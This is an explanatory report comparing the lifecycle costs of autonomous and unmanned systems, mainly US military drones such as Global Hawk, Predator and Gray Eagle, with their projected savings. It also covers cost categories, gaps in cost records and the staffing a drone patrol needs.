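# The lifecycle costs of autonomous systems compared with their projected savings

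## What belongs in the lifecycle cost of an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions for a period of time, in conditions that nobody fully specified in advance. Driverless taxis are the familiar example, but mines, ports, railways and armed forces also run such machines. Buyers want them partly because some jobs are dangerous and some last longer than a crew can stay alert. Labor savings are the easiest benefit to put in a budget, because a driver or a pilot costs a known amount per year and a machine with nobody aboard seems to save exactly that amount. People now make the same case for AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction.

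The lifecycle cost of an autonomous system includes buying the machine, repairing it, updating its software, retesting it after each update, and paying someone to take over when it meets a situation it cannot handle. It also includes the cost of the system's mistakes, some of which a person would not have made. The buyer saves only the difference between these costs and the wage of the worker replaced, and loses money if the costs are higher than the wage.

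*The autonomy paradox* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) makes the pessimistic case in its strongest form, arguing that systems designed to reduce the need for operators end up requiring more people to support them. Its main example is unmanned aircraft, which fly without a crew on board but need several shifts of operators, maintainers and intelligence analysts on the ground. The article compares no costs and counts no staff, so its claim is too strong as a general law. It does show that eliminating one job title does not necessarily reduce the total labor required.

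### Automated, remotely operated and autonomous machines

"Unmanned" and "uncrewed" mean only that nobody is on board. Much of the cost depends on who or what now does the crew's work.

A remotely operated vehicle still has a pilot or driver to pay, though that person sits somewhere else. An automated machine carries out a narrow set of tasks by itself in well-defined surroundings. Armed Forces Journal gives the example of the air-launched cruise missile, which flies a path programmed before launch. An autonomous system has to cope with surroundings that nobody has arranged for it. According to the magazine, it must be able to look after itself and act without outside control.

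The US Department of Defense (DoD) uses a narrower test for weapons. Under DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs their approval, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands on its own is therefore semi-autonomous if a person picks every target, while a weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous even if an operator watches it, ready to override. This makes the official label a poor guide to staffing. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, "autonomous weapons" also has no settled meaning in wider use, and writers routinely conflate related terms.

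The broader, everyday definition is more useful for analyzing costs, but one vehicle can operate in all three modes, each with different costs, in a single trip. It may follow a fixed route on a closed road, then steer itself around an obstacle, and then stop and wait for a remote driver.

### Lifecycle cost

Lifecycle cost is everything a system costs from development through purchase, use and upkeep to disposal. The Pentagon's cost analysis office states the principle firmly in OSD CAPE's *Operating and Support Cost-Estimating Guide* (2014): an estimate should capture all costs of a program, whichever budget pays for them and whoever controls the money. The largest part is usually what comes after the system enters service. The Pentagon calls this operating and support (O&S) cost and divides it into five categories. Roye and Kaduru (2025), in *Enterprise Visibility and Management of Operating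 and Support Cost (EVAMOSC)*, a briefing on the department's database of actual costs, list the current contents:

- Unit-level personnel: the operators, maintainers and other support staff of the unit that uses the system.
- Unit operations: fuel and electricity, training munitions, support services, travel and transport.
- Maintenance: spare parts, and repairs at depots and other workshops outside the unit.
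- Sustaining support: training specific to the system, engineering, program management, technical manuals and simulators.
- Continuing system improvements: hardware modifications, software maintenance, better performance and longer service life.

OSD CAPE's 2014 guide had a sixth category, indirect support, which covered items such as base services and general training, but the 2025 list drops it. The change matters when pricing a job that a machine might take over, because a soldier who leaves the force also stops using base services. Cost analysts now put such items under total ownership cost, which OSD CAPE's *DoD Cost Estimating Guide* (2025) defines as lifecycle cost plus related infrastructure and business costs that do not necessarily belong to one program.

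Operating and support (O&S) costs have historically made up about 70 percent of a weapon system's lifecycle cost, according to *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Jones, White and colleagues (2014) examined 37 Air Force and Navy programs in *Investigation into the Ratio of Operating and Support Costs to Life-Cycle Costs* and found an average nearer 55 percent, with wide variation. They traced the older figure to a mixture of estimates by program offices, according to an excerpt in *Ratio of sustainment to acquisition costs* (2020), a post on the defense procurement blog Acquisition Talk. Their own figure came from the services' records of actual costs, which GAO found have gaps, so 55 percent is probably somewhat low. Either way, a buyer who looks only at the purchase price misses about half the lifecycle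 cost or more.

The O&S share also varies by type of system. In the same post, Acquisition Talk reports a share of less than 10 percent for missiles, which fly once, and a high share for unmanned aircraft. It attributes the high share partly to most unmanned aircraft being cheap to buy, and partly to their needing many operators and a lot of ground equipment. A high share doesn't prove that unmanned aircraft are expensive to run. A drone that cost a tenth as much as a fighter to buy and a fifth as much to run would have a higher O&S share than the fighter, even though it would be far cheaper to buy and to run.

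### The net saving, term by term

The cases in this report, from military drones to AI agents, need one method of accounting. The following formula serves for all of them:

Net saving per unit of work = human cost avoided − (purchase cost ÷ work delivered) − remaining labor − maintenance − software upkeep − testing − extra failure losses

A unit of work might be a flying hour, a tonne of ore moved or a finished piece of paperwork. Human cost avoided means the full cost of the people who no longer do the job, not only their pay. For a member of the US armed forces, Roye and Kaduru also count housing and food allowances, special pay, pension accrual, future retiree health care, the employer's social security contribution and the cost of moving people between postings. Leaving these out understates how much the machine saves.

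Purchase cost includes the buyer's share of development and of eventual disposal. The buyer spreads this cost over the work the machine delivers, so a machine that stands idle half the time costs twice as much to own per hour of work as one that is never idle. Lifecycle cost also includes sunk costs, which a program has already incurred and cannot readily recover. OSD CAPE's 2025 guide tells analysts to keep these in the estimate. Someone deciding whether to keep an existing fleet can reasonably ignore sunk costs, but they have to be counted when working out whether the fleet ever saved money.

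Remaining labor covers remote drivers, supervisors, the crews who fetch stranded vehicles and, for AI agents, the people who check the output. Maintenance and software upkeep keep a fielded system usable, which the military calls sustainment. Testing takes place before first use and again later, because DoD requires more tests when a weapon's design changes after its initial operational trials. Failure losses include only the losses beyond what a person would have caused. If the machine crashes less often than people do, this term is negative and adds to the saving.

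To avoid double counting, the lifecycle cost includes only the extra purchase, maintenance and fuel costs of the driverless version when the worker it replaces also used a machine, as a truck driver does. Similarly, a mechanic's wages are counted only once, under either labor or maintenance.

The result is sensitive to which costs are included, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a driver costs $50 an hour in total. Driverless equipment adds $200,000 to the price of a truck that works 20,000 hours over ten years, or $10 an hour. The proposal also allows for extra maintenance, testing and failures, but it leaves out two costs that total $25 per truck-hour. A remote supervisor costs $60 an hour and watches four trucks, which adds $15. A software contract costs $400,000 a year for a fleet of 20 trucks that together work 40,000 hours a year, which adds $10.

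| Invented figures, per hour of work | Proposal | Full account |
|---|---|---|
| Human cost avoided | $50 | $50 |
| Purchase cost, spread over hours worked | −$10 | −$10 |
| Extra maintenance | −$5 | −$5 |
| Testing | −$3 | −$3 |
| Extra failure losses | −$2 | −$2 |
| Remaining labor | left out | −$15 |
| Software upkeep | left out | −$10 |
| Net saving | $30 | $5 |

The wage saving is real in both columns because nobody drives the truck, but the full account reduces the net saving by five sixths. If the owner retires the equipment after five years instead of ten, the purchase term doubles to $20 and the remaining saving becomes a loss of $5 an hour. Errors can also understate the saving. If the $50 were pay alone, and pension and health costs added another $15, the full account would show a saving of $20 an hour. Because the net saving is the difference between two larger sums, a modest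 error in either can be larger than the saving itself.

### What a fair comparison needs

A projected saving is the amount forecast when a system is proposed or approved. A realized saving is the reduction in actual costs after the system enters use, measured against a stated alternative.

A fair comparison requires the autonomous system and its alternative to deliver the same output. Military analysts commonly divide O&S cost by flying hours, steaming hours or driving hours, as OSD CAPE's 2025 guide describes. Hours are convenient, but an hour in transit is worth less than an hour over the area being watched. A cautious driverless truck may move less ore per hour than a human driver would, but it may also work through every shift change. Dividing cost by tonnes delivered instead of hours would account for both effects.

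Both sides of the comparison must also cover the same period and the same number of machines. For example, GAO reports that the estimated total O&S cost of the Navy's MH-60S, a crewed helicopter, rose 295 percent above the 2002 baseline. Over the same span, the Navy bought 38 more helicopters and extended their planned life from 30 years to 50. The estimate per helicopter still nearly doubled, rising 96 percent, but comparing the 295 percent figure with an unmanned aircraft's cost per unit would lead to a badly wrong conclusion.

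The alternative that an autonomous system is compared with has to be something the buyer could have done. Almost any replacement looks good next to an old crewed fleet with worn-out parts, so a new crewed design is often a better comparison. For some jobs, the realistic alternative is a cheaper tool that helps the existing crew, or doing the job less often.

Last, the comparison should rest on actual costs, but the public evidence is weaker than it looks because official figures for O&S "cost growth" compare one forecast with an earlier one. Until December 2025, the law defined growth as critical when a new estimate was at least 25 percent above the latest independent estimate or 50 percent above the original baseline. GAO found that 14 of the 36 systems the Pentagon reviewed in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 had critical growth by that measure. Twelve of the 14 had longer planned lives or support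 periods, and 11 had grown in number, neither of which is waste. But the new estimates for 11 of the 14 also included costs that the earlier ones had omitted, such as contractor costs for the Gray Eagle drone, so those earlier forecasts had been too low from the start.

Crewed systems have this problem too. The Army had assumed one operator for the utility versions of its Joint Light Tactical Vehicle and later planned for two, with three for versions that carry heavy weapons. If a projected saving compares optimistic forecasts for both the machine and the crew, it could be too high or too low. For the labor term, Roye and Kaduru recommend checking a program's stated staffing requirements against the headcounts that units actually recorded.

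### How a cost goes missing

Even actual costs are only as good as the records. Army and Navy program officials told GAO of costs in all five categories that the services' databases had not always captured:

- the time of operators and other staff who work on more than one system;
- some running costs, such as vehicle fuel, that are hard to assign to a particular system;
- some unscheduled repairs at depots;
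- some contractor support, because nobody had clearly required contractors to report it or enforced the requirement;
- some modernization work, which the services had booked as research and development because it involved new development.

Costs can be left out of an aircraft's record without anyone hiding them. A technician may maintain the data links of two kinds of aircraft while the service pays the salary through the technician's unit. Unless somebody splits the hours, one or both aircraft will appear to need less labor than they do. Similarly, if the service pays for a navigation software upgrade from the development budget, the upgrade counts as an acquisition cost and does not appear in the aircraft's O&S record. It is still part of the lifecycle cost, but a comparison of O&S costs alone omits it.

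Unmanned and autonomous systems often rely on shared staff, contractors and continuing software development, so these gaps probably make such systems look cheaper relative to crewed ones. GAO did not test this, and crewed aircraft also rely on shared staff and contractors. Contractors are the clearest example, because the Pentagon's definition of unit-level personnel includes them but the manpower costs that Roye and Kaduru describe cover only military and civilian government staff. If a contractor replaces a soldier at the same price, the recorded manpower cost falls but total spending stays the same.

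The Pentagon has begun to close some of the gaps. GAO reports that the services are adding steps to capture personnel time, fuel and unscheduled repairs, and specifying what contractors must report. The 2025 cost categories also cover more modernization costs, although moving a cost into O&S makes the next estimate look as if costs have grown. But in December 2025 Congress reduced public scrutiny by no longer requiring the services to report O&S cost growth to it. The services must still prepare independent cost estimates every five years.

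## Have unmanned aircraft cost less than crewed ones?

In 2015 the US Navy was starting to consider a successor to the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet, a carrier-based fighter due to retire in the mid-2030s. *The $100 Billion Question* (2015), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that a highly automated, uncrewed successor would save the Navy at least $30 billion over 30 years, and more likely over $100 billion.

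Nearly all of that saving comes from flying less, and little of it from pilots' pay. Pilots lose their skills without practice, so a crewed squadron uses many of its flying hours to keep them current, and the Navy has to buy extra aircraft to fly those hours. Software doesn't need practice flights, and a remote operator who assigns the mission but doesn't fly the aircraft can do much of the training in a simulator.

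The CNAS paper puts the crewed fleet at 463 aircraft: 240 in ten air wings, 89 in a training squadron, 49 in depot maintenance and 85 to replace crashes over 25 years. Its conservative case directly cuts only the training squadron, from 89 aircraft to 16, but fewer aircraft are then in the depot and fewer crash. If the remaining trainers each fly as many hours as before, then at the paper's rates the fleet would be about 364 aircraft and would fly about 500,000 fewer hours. At the price of the F-35C, the Navy's newest fighter ($130 million each and $29,000 an hour), these reductions would save about $27 billion, close to the paper's minimum. The larger figure also assumes that squadrons no longer fly just to keep pilots in practice.

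CNAS calls the study a "think piece", and its results depend on several simplifying assumptions. It assumes that the technology has matured and that the pilotless version is at least as capable as the crewed one and costs the same to buy. It leaves out research and development on the grounds that both versions would need about the same amount. It also leaves out some savings, such as those from a smaller initial training system for pilots, which may be significant. *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes some estimates that training a drone pilot costs the Air Force 95 percent less than training a conventional one.

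This projection can't yet be compared with actual savings, because the aircraft would not enter service until the 2030s. The drones that the US has flown in large numbers do a different job. They watch the ground for many hours at a time, and any savings would come from flying more.

### The RQ-4 and the P-8

The Congressional Budget Office's 2021 *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* compared the actual and projected costs of three unmanned aircraft and six crewed ones with similar surveillance missions. The unmanned aircraft flew about twice as many hours a year because they stayed up longer on each flight. They also cost less to buy and less per hour to run, but they crashed or were shot down considerably more often.

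Size explains part of the difference in running costs between crewed and unmanned aircraft. According to Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft*, the MQ-1 Predator and MQ-9 Reaper drones cost roughly $5,000 or less per flying hour, as did the RC-26, a small crewed turboprop. The E-8, a large crewed radar aircraft, cost about $100,000 per hour.

Other published figures for drones are much lower. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Hoehn, Sayler and DeVine 2022), a Congressional Research Service report, gives an hourly rate of $652 for the Reaper and $8,130 for the A-10C, a crewed attack jet. These are the rates that one part of the Defense Department charges another to borrow an aircraft, and outside users pay different ones, so they are a poor guide to what the aircraft costs.

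CBO compared the full lifecycle costs of the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large, high-flying Air Force drone, and the P-8, a crewed Navy patrol aircraft based on an airliner. The RQ-4's recurring costs per flying hour were 38 percent lower, but its lifecycle costs were only 17 percent lower, even though it also cost less to buy.

The explanation is how long each aircraft lasts. Acquisition Talk quotes dollar figures from the full report, which imply each aircraft's lifetime. Lifecycle cost per hour minus recurring cost per hour is the purchase cost per hour. Dividing the aircraft's price by that amount gives the lifetime, in hours, that CBO must have used.

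| | RQ-4 (unmanned) | P-8 (crewed) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle cost per flying hour | $35,200 | $42,300 |
| Recurring cost per flying hour | $18,700 | $29,900 |
| Purchase cost per flying hour (the difference) | $16,500 | $12,400 |
| Average acquisition cost per aircraft | $239 million | $307 million |
| Implied flying hours over its life | about 14,500 | about 24,800 |
| Flying hours per year | 945 | 589 |

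Each RQ-4's price was spread over about 60 percent as many hours as a P-8's. If the RQ-4 had lasted as many hours as the P-8, its lifecycle cost would have been about $28,300 an hour, a third less than the P-8's.

Losses are one reason for the RQ-4's short life. Between 1994 and 2019 the Air Force lost RQ-4s at a rate of 23 per million flying hours, while the Navy had not lost a single P-8. At that rate an RQ-4 has roughly a 28 percent chance of being destroyed within 14,500 hours. The accident rate has fallen over time, so the risk for a newer aircraft is probably lower.

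Multiplying the recurring cost per hour by the hours flown per year gives $17.7 million a year for an RQ-4 and $17.6 million for a P-8. Keeping one of each in service therefore costs about the same, and the RQ-4's 38 percent advantage in cost per hour comes entirely from flying more hours. A buyer who needs those hours still saves money, because about 11 RQ-4s can fly 10,000 hours a year, while the same total would take 17 P-8s. The saving disappears if the RQ-4s don't fly the extra hours.

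Early retirement would remove the saving quickly. The table below keeps everything in CBO's estimate the same except the RQ-4's service life.

| RQ-4 service life at 945 hours a year | Lifecycle cost per hour | Compared with the P-8 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 years (same total hours as the P-8) | $28,300 | 33% less |
| 15 years (implied by CBO's figures) | $35,200 | 17% less |
| 12 years | $39,800 | 6% less |
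| 10.7 years | $42,300 | equal |
| 8 years | $50,300 | 19% more |

The P-8's figures are uncertain too, mostly in ways that favor the RQ-4. At the projected 589 hours a year, a P-8 would take 42 years to fly 24,800 hours, which is a long time to keep an aircraft, although the fleet has lately flown more hours a year than projected. If the Navy retired the P-8 after 30 years at the projected rate, the RQ-4's advantage would grow to about a quarter. The P-8's recurring cost is also a projection, whereas the RQ-4's is an average of actual costs from 2014 to 2018. Acquisition Talk points out that the P-8 was early in its life, when costs tend to be low.

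The two aircraft have different capabilities, however. The P-8 can carry far more equipment, and CBO notes that having people on board may make some missions more valuable or more likely to succeed, while a drone is better suited to long flights and to places where a crew could be captured or killed. Acquisition Talk suggests a closer match between the EQ-4B, a version of the Global Hawk, and the E-11A, a crewed business jet. Both carried the same equipment for relaying radio messages between ground units. That comparison would need to include coverage as well as cost per hour. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found that the first two EQ-4Bs provided 36 percent of the round-the-clock coverage that commanders had asked for. The share later rose to about 50 percent, and other aircraft, such as the business jets, had to provide the rest.

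### Global Hawk and the U-2

The best-known comparison for the RQ-4 is with the U-2, a crewed spy plane from the 1950s that the Air Force expected it to replace. The history is useful because planners stated the replacement plan explicitly, set a schedule for it, and then had to defend it with numbers.

Global Hawk began in 1994 as a demonstration. The seven demonstrators did well enough to fly over Afghanistan and Iraq, and in March 2001 the Pentagon approved a program to buy 63 aircraft much like them. A year later the Air Force decided it wanted a larger aircraft that could carry cameras, radar and equipment for intercepting signals at the same time, and wanted it quickly. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2006) reports that production of the bigger RQ-4B began in 2004, before anyone had built a prototype and while its main sensors were still in development. Within a year engineers had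 made more than 2,000 changes to a set of 1,400 drawings. The company building the tail scrapped seven of the first eight main structural parts.

By January 2006 the cost per aircraft, including development, had risen 73 percent, from $75.6 million to $130.5 million in constant dollars. Development accounted for about three fifths of the increase, as its cost had more than doubled and was now spread over 51 aircraft instead of 63. CNAS later left development costs out of its comparison, treating them as roughly equal for crewed and uncrewed designs.

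The official reports understated the growth at first. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, the Pentagon must notify Congress when a program's unit cost rises past set limits. In April 2005 the Air Force reported an 18 percent rise in the procurement cost per aircraft. GAO found that the Air Force had left out $401 million and that the true increase was 31 percent.

In 2005 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ordered the U-2's retirement, and in 2006 the Air Force planned a transition to the Block 30 version of Global Hawk. The dates were only targets, according to *Global Hawk* (Fox, Kodzwa and colleagues, 2011), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses. Congress barred the Air Force from retiring any U-2s until the Pentagon certified that doing so would leave no gap in intelligence. GAO had found that the Air Force bought the larger Global Hawk without the usual formal comparison against existing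 aircraft, including the U-2. So the Air Force had committed to a replacement before establishing that it would be cheaper or better.

Block 30 went through its main operational test between October 2010 and January 2011. Three aircraft were required to keep one working over its target for 55 percent of a 30-day period. DOT&E measured 27 percent and expected about 45 percent once spare parts arrived. At a slower pace of two or three flights a week, the system supplied about 40 percent of the coverage requested. The imaging sensors mostly met or exceeded their requirements, but parts failed too often, and the maintenance manuals and training were incomplete. DOT&E judged Block 30 not effective for near-continuous surveillance, which is the purpose of a long-endurance drone.

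In April 2011 the program breached the cost law again, and in January 2012 the Pentagon decided to cancel Block 30 and keep the U-2. Deputy Defense Secretary Ash Carter said Block 30 had "priced itself out of" its mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force's chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, told Congress that the two aircraft cost about the same to operate, $32,000 an hour, and that keeping the U-2 would save $2.5 billion over five years. He also said the U-2 had better sensors. AIN's *U.S. Air Force Defends Global Hawk Grounding Decision* (2012) reports that the Air Force did not think giving the drone equally good sensors was worth the cost.

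Northrop Grumman, which makes Global Hawk, disputed how the Air Force had calculated the hourly figure. Even if the Air Force's numbers are right, most of the $2.5 billion saving probably came from not buying new drones rather than from lower running costs. AIN presumed that the saving included the 13 Block 30 aircraft that the Air Force would no longer buy. The three Global Hawks ordered for 2012 cost $484.6 million, and at that price 13 more would cost about $2.1 billion. The U-2s were already paid for, so keeping them could save money even if a new crewed aircraft would cost more than a new drone.

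Congress refused to let the Air Force retire Block 30, and the drone's hourly cost then fell. The average in CBO's study, $18,700 an hour for all RQ-4s between 2014 and 2018, is 42 percent below Schwartz's figure. The two numbers may not cover exactly the same costs, and one is for a single variant, but a large fall is plausible. By 2015 the fleet of 37 RQ-4s was flying more than 32,000 hours a year, and CSIS notes that personnel costs barely change with the number of hours flown. When most of a fleet's costs are fixed, flying more lowers the cost per hour. The 2012 comparison was made when Global Hawks were unreliable, short of spare parts and still being delivered.

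The Air Force retired Block 30 in 2022, while the U-2 stayed in service. The variant was declared operational in August 2011, so the earliest aircraft served about 11 years and later ones less. Based on the table above, an RQ-4 retired after 11 years at the fleet's average flying rate would have cost about $41,700 an hour over its life, nearly the same as a P-8. This estimate is rough because it applies fleet-wide averages to one variant, but it suggests that most of the lifecycle saving in CBO's comparison disappeared for these aircraft, even though their running costs had fallen as hoped.

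### Why Global Hawk grew and Predator did not

The estimated procurement cost per Global Hawk rose by 23 percent between 2007 and 2010, after the program had been given a new and supposedly realistic baseline. Fox and colleagues attributed 20 percent of the increase to sensors, 15 percent to spare parts, and 14 percent to buying a larger share of the more expensive versions. Crewed surveillance aircraft would also have needed sensors and spare parts.

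Redesigning the ground stations accounted for 9 percent of the cost growth, and redesigning the communications system for 5 percent. Together, about a seventh of the growth came from equipment that a crewed aircraft would need less of or not at all. Both redesigns were already in the program's requirements in 2007, but the estimate had left them out.

The study ranks poor performance by the government and its contractors as the leading cause, followed by unrealistic estimates of cost and schedule. It does not put a dollar figure on each cause, because a bad schedule made bad management more likely and the effects of the two could not be separated. It calls the schedule, the missing content and, to a lesser extent, the low estimates "birth defects", because all of them could have been known in 2007.

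The Predator is the natural comparison for the Global Hawk, since it too was unmanned, began as a demonstration in 1994 and was rushed into war. The Air Force kept buying Predators very similar to the ones it had tested. When it wanted something bigger, it set up a separate program for the Predator B, later called the Reaper, with mostly mature technology and two prototypes already built. GAO reports that officials first planned an approach closer to the Global Hawk's, but senior leaders intervened. A group of senior Air Force executives also screened commanders' many requests for new features.

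| Constant 2006 dollars | Global Hawk | Predator B |
|---|---|---|
| Period measured | March 2001 to January 2006 | February 2004 to January 2006 |
| Planned aircraft | 63, cut to 51 | 63, unchanged |
| Development cost | +166% | +16% |
| Cost per aircraft, with development | $75.6 million to $130.5 million (+73%) | $17.3 million to $19.2 million (+11%) |

The comparison slightly favors the Predator B, because problems had had less than two years to emerge. Its program also had flaws. The Air Force approved it without formal requirements or an analysis of alternatives, and planned to buy 21 aircraft before the main operational tests, knowing that about ten of them would need modification. Still, both aircraft were unmanned and from the same era, so it is hard to explain such a large difference by the absence of a crew. The decision to design, test and build a new aircraft at the same time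 explains it much better.

The growth in the RQ-4's price consumed the saving, regardless of who was at fault. The $239 million that CBO used for the average RQ-4 is about three times the 2001 estimate, and inflation accounts for only a small part of the increase. If the original price, adjusted for inflation, had come to $100 million, the purchase cost over 14,500 hours would have been about $6,900 an hour and the lifecycle cost $25,600 an hour, some 39 percent below the P-8's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the aircraft the Air Force bought, because the one planned in 2001 was smaller and could do less, but the early enthusiasm for the drone was based on roughly that price.

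### Cheaper hours and a bigger bill

A lower cost per hour reduces spending only if drone hours replace crewed hours, and in the Air Force they mostly did not. CSIS found that the crewed U-2 fleet flew a steady 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year from 2010 to 2017, while the unmanned RQ-4 fleet's annual hours grew to twice that. Predator and Reaper drones together flew 385,000 hours in 2017, about six times the total for all of the Air Force's crewed surveillance aircraft.

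Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan had wanted far more surveillance than the crewed fleet could supply, and they kept asking for more once drones could supply it. CSIS concludes that the drone units and their staff added to the force and its costs. In the formula for net saving, the human cost avoided was therefore close to zero, and the many ground crew needed for each patrol were an additional cost.

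The Air Force bought a great deal of surveillance that it could hardly have afforded with crewed aircraft, and by CBO's figures it paid less for each hour, so the purchase was not a failure. But a forecast that the drones would shrink the budget would have been far off. Cost per flying hour also does not reflect what each hour was worth, since it counts the 385,000th hour in full, however little the commander who requested it would have paid for it.

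The Air Force's experience suggests that commanders fly an aircraft more when it becomes cheaper to fly. This could reduce the savings CNAS projected for its pilotless fighter, which came from keeping the aircraft on the ground between deployments. Carrier aircraft may be different because the Navy sets their deployments by the ships' schedule, but the savings would still depend on the Navy leaving capable aircraft parked.

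### Gray Eagle and the crewed systems around it

The Army's main large drone, the MQ-1C Gray Eagle, is more automated than the Air Force's Predators were. It takes off and lands by itself, and its operator controls it by pointing and clicking, while Predator pilots used a stick and throttle. If automation made an aircraft's costs gradually rise after it entered service, one might expect to see that in the Gray Eagle.

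Its estimated operating and support cost did rise. In the Army's 2023 review it stood 31 percent above the estimate from 2017, an increase of $4.6 billion in 2024 dollars, according to GAO. The cost per unit also rose by 31 percent, so a larger fleet was not the reason. The Army gave several causes:

- It now planned to support the aircraft for six more years.
- Crew and maintainer costs had gone up.
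- The 2017 estimate had omitted contractors' engineering work, including work on hardware and software.
- The new estimate included a share of labor and other services used by several systems, and updated sunk costs.

Some of the $4.6 billion pays for supporting the aircraft through six more years of flying, but the Army would have had to pay for the omitted engineering work in any case. GAO does not divide the amount among the causes, so the share due to software is unknown. The omission is still a reason to be cautious about early estimates for automated aircraft, because software engineering is part of what replaces a pilot's skill.

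Of the 36 systems reviewed, 14 had cost growth that counted as critical, and Gray Eagle was the only unmanned aircraft among them. Two of the others were missiles, and 11 were crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft. The table compares Gray Eagle with the crewed systems for which GAO gives both total and per-unit cost growth since the last independent estimate.

| System | Last independent estimate | Growth in total O&S estimate | Growth per unit |
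|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Eagle drone | 2017 | 31% | 31% |
| Joint Light Tactical Vehicle | 2019 | 161% | 82% |
| LPD-17 amphibious transport ship | 2019 | 43% | 43% |
| Arleigh Burke class destroyer | 2017 | 67% | 26% |

Estimated cost per unit grew more for two of the three crewed systems than for the Gray Eagle drone, and slightly less for the third. Only total estimates are available for two crewed naval aircraft. These rose by 78 percent from 2010 for the MH-60S helicopter and by 26 percent from 2013 for the Advanced Hawkeye, a radar aircraft. Gray Eagle's 31 percent increase was the second smallest among the ten systems that GAO measured this way.

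Cost estimates for crewed aircraft have also grown, which changes the earlier comparisons. The P-8's total estimate was 61 percent above its 2004 baseline, partly because the Navy had bought 20 more aircraft and added capabilities. The Super Hornet's estimate in the 2022 review was 179 percent above its 2012 estimate. CNAS used the Super Hornet's actual operating costs to build its model. If crewed aircraft cost more than planned, a drone that replaces them can save more than planned, even if its own costs also rise.

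This evidence does not prove that costs grow less for unmanned systems than for crewed ones. It includes only one drone, and every system in it had already crossed the threshold, so it cannot show how often unmanned programs do so compared with crewed ones. The 2022 reviews also include a counterexample, the Army's Common Remotely Operated Weapons Station, a gun mount that a soldier fires from inside an armored vehicle. Its estimated operating and support cost was 335 percent higher than in 2017. The Army attributed part of the growth to internal factors rather than national security requirements, and its remedies, which include a much-delayed software update, are meant to prevent avoidable breakage. The station lets the gunner work from behind armor, but it does not save the gunner's wage because the gunner still rides in the vehicle.

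## How many people does a system without a crew still need?

Blackhurst, Gresham and Stone gave several reasons in Armed Forces Journal for the autonomy paradox, their claim that machines meant to replace operators end up needing more people. Driving a robot by remote control takes all of the operator's attention. More autonomy frees the operator for other work, but the robot then often acts on its own in situations it can't handle, and people trust it more than they should. A highly autonomous robot is also hard to understand, so its operators spend time working out what it is doing and why. The article also cites a rule that the computer scientist Robin Murphy drew from search-and-rescue work, that robots always turn out less autonomous than planned and that this leaves people with coordination problems nobody prepared for.

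These reasons explain why a system without a crew still needs some people, but not why it would need more than before. Checking whether it does requires a headcount, and the most detailed public ones are for the Air Force's large drones. They are a weak test of autonomy because people on the ground control these aircraft for most of the flight, so the headcounts mostly measure the labor that remote control requires. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, explained for the Mitchell Institute (2017) that the service now calls the aircraft "remotely piloted" because people had taken "unmanned" to mean fully autonomous.

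### One patrol, job by job

The Air Force counts drone staff by the patrol, which keeps one aircraft over an area around the clock. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, a Predator or Reaper patrol took about 170 people. A Global Hawk patrol took about 260, including some 160 imagery analysts, which left about 100 people for all other work.

A graphic in The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* breaks down the staff of a 24-hour patrol by job. Its figures add up to 212, so it evidently includes some people left out of the Air Force's figure of 170, which makes the proportions more useful than the total.

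| Where they work | Jobs | People |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and recovery, near the runway | 4 pilots, 4 sensor operators, 55 maintainers | 63 |
| Mission control | 10 pilots, 10 sensor operators, 10 mission coordinators, 8 maintainers, 16 leaders | 54 |
| Analysis centers | 30 video staff, 12 signals intelligence staff, 16 weapons and tactics staff, 14 maintainers, 23 leaders | 95 |
| Total | | 212 |

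Only 28 of the 212 people fly the aircraft or operate the cameras, while 77 maintain equipment. The patrol uses four aircraft, which helps explain the number of maintainers.

Shift work accounts for much of the rest. At any moment, a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator run the mission, according to Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*. A week has 168 hours, so filling one seat around the clock takes just over four people who each spend 40 hours a week in it. With ten people per seat, each spends about 17 hours a week there, and the rest of their time presumably goes on briefings, training, leave and other duties. The U.S. Air Force notes that people in every career field work revolving shifts during a patrol, so each mechanic's or analyst's position also needs several people.

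Mission crews in the United States control the aircraft by satellite, and the U.S. Air Force explains that the delay on the link makes takeoff and landing difficult. The pilots near the runway therefore fly those phases by direct radio. Neither a crewed aircraft nor a drone that could take off and land by itself would need these eight people.

### Labor that moved and labor that is new

People on the ground do work that moved there from the cockpit, as well as new work that arises because the drone collects more data than crewed aircraft used to.

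At first, uncrewed aircraft seemed to need fewer people. Watling (2024) recounts in *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces* that a Predator or Reaper needed a crew of two, and a long mission needed three or four such crews. Watching the same place continuously with crewed aircraft would have taken more aircraft, plus teams on standby to rescue pilots who were shot down. A Predator could stay airborne for 22 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Indispensable Weapon*.

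That advantage shrinks when the job is short or the airfield is basic. The Air Force's special operations command considered using the Reaper to support small teams in isolated places, where it had been using the U-28A, a crewed turboprop. The drone's 32-hour endurance was attractive. But Niles reports in *Unmanned Aircraft Need Too Many People Says Air Force Commander* that the command's leader, Lieutenant General James Slife, pointed out that the Reaper needed one ground crew for takeoff and landing and another to run a mobile air conditioner for its electronics. It also needed a longer runway than the crewed alternatives. Slife thought the Reaper could become more suitable but hadn't yet seen a version that was.

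The new labor was in analyzing what the aircraft collected. While a Reaper crew watched one spot, the aircraft could also record a much wider area and intercept signals, and it took many analysts and technicians to interpret all of this material. Watling says one Reaper patrol in the 2010s needed up to 150 people. Automated analysis has since reduced that number, but he says the staff who process the material still far outnumber those who used to support aerial reconnaissance.

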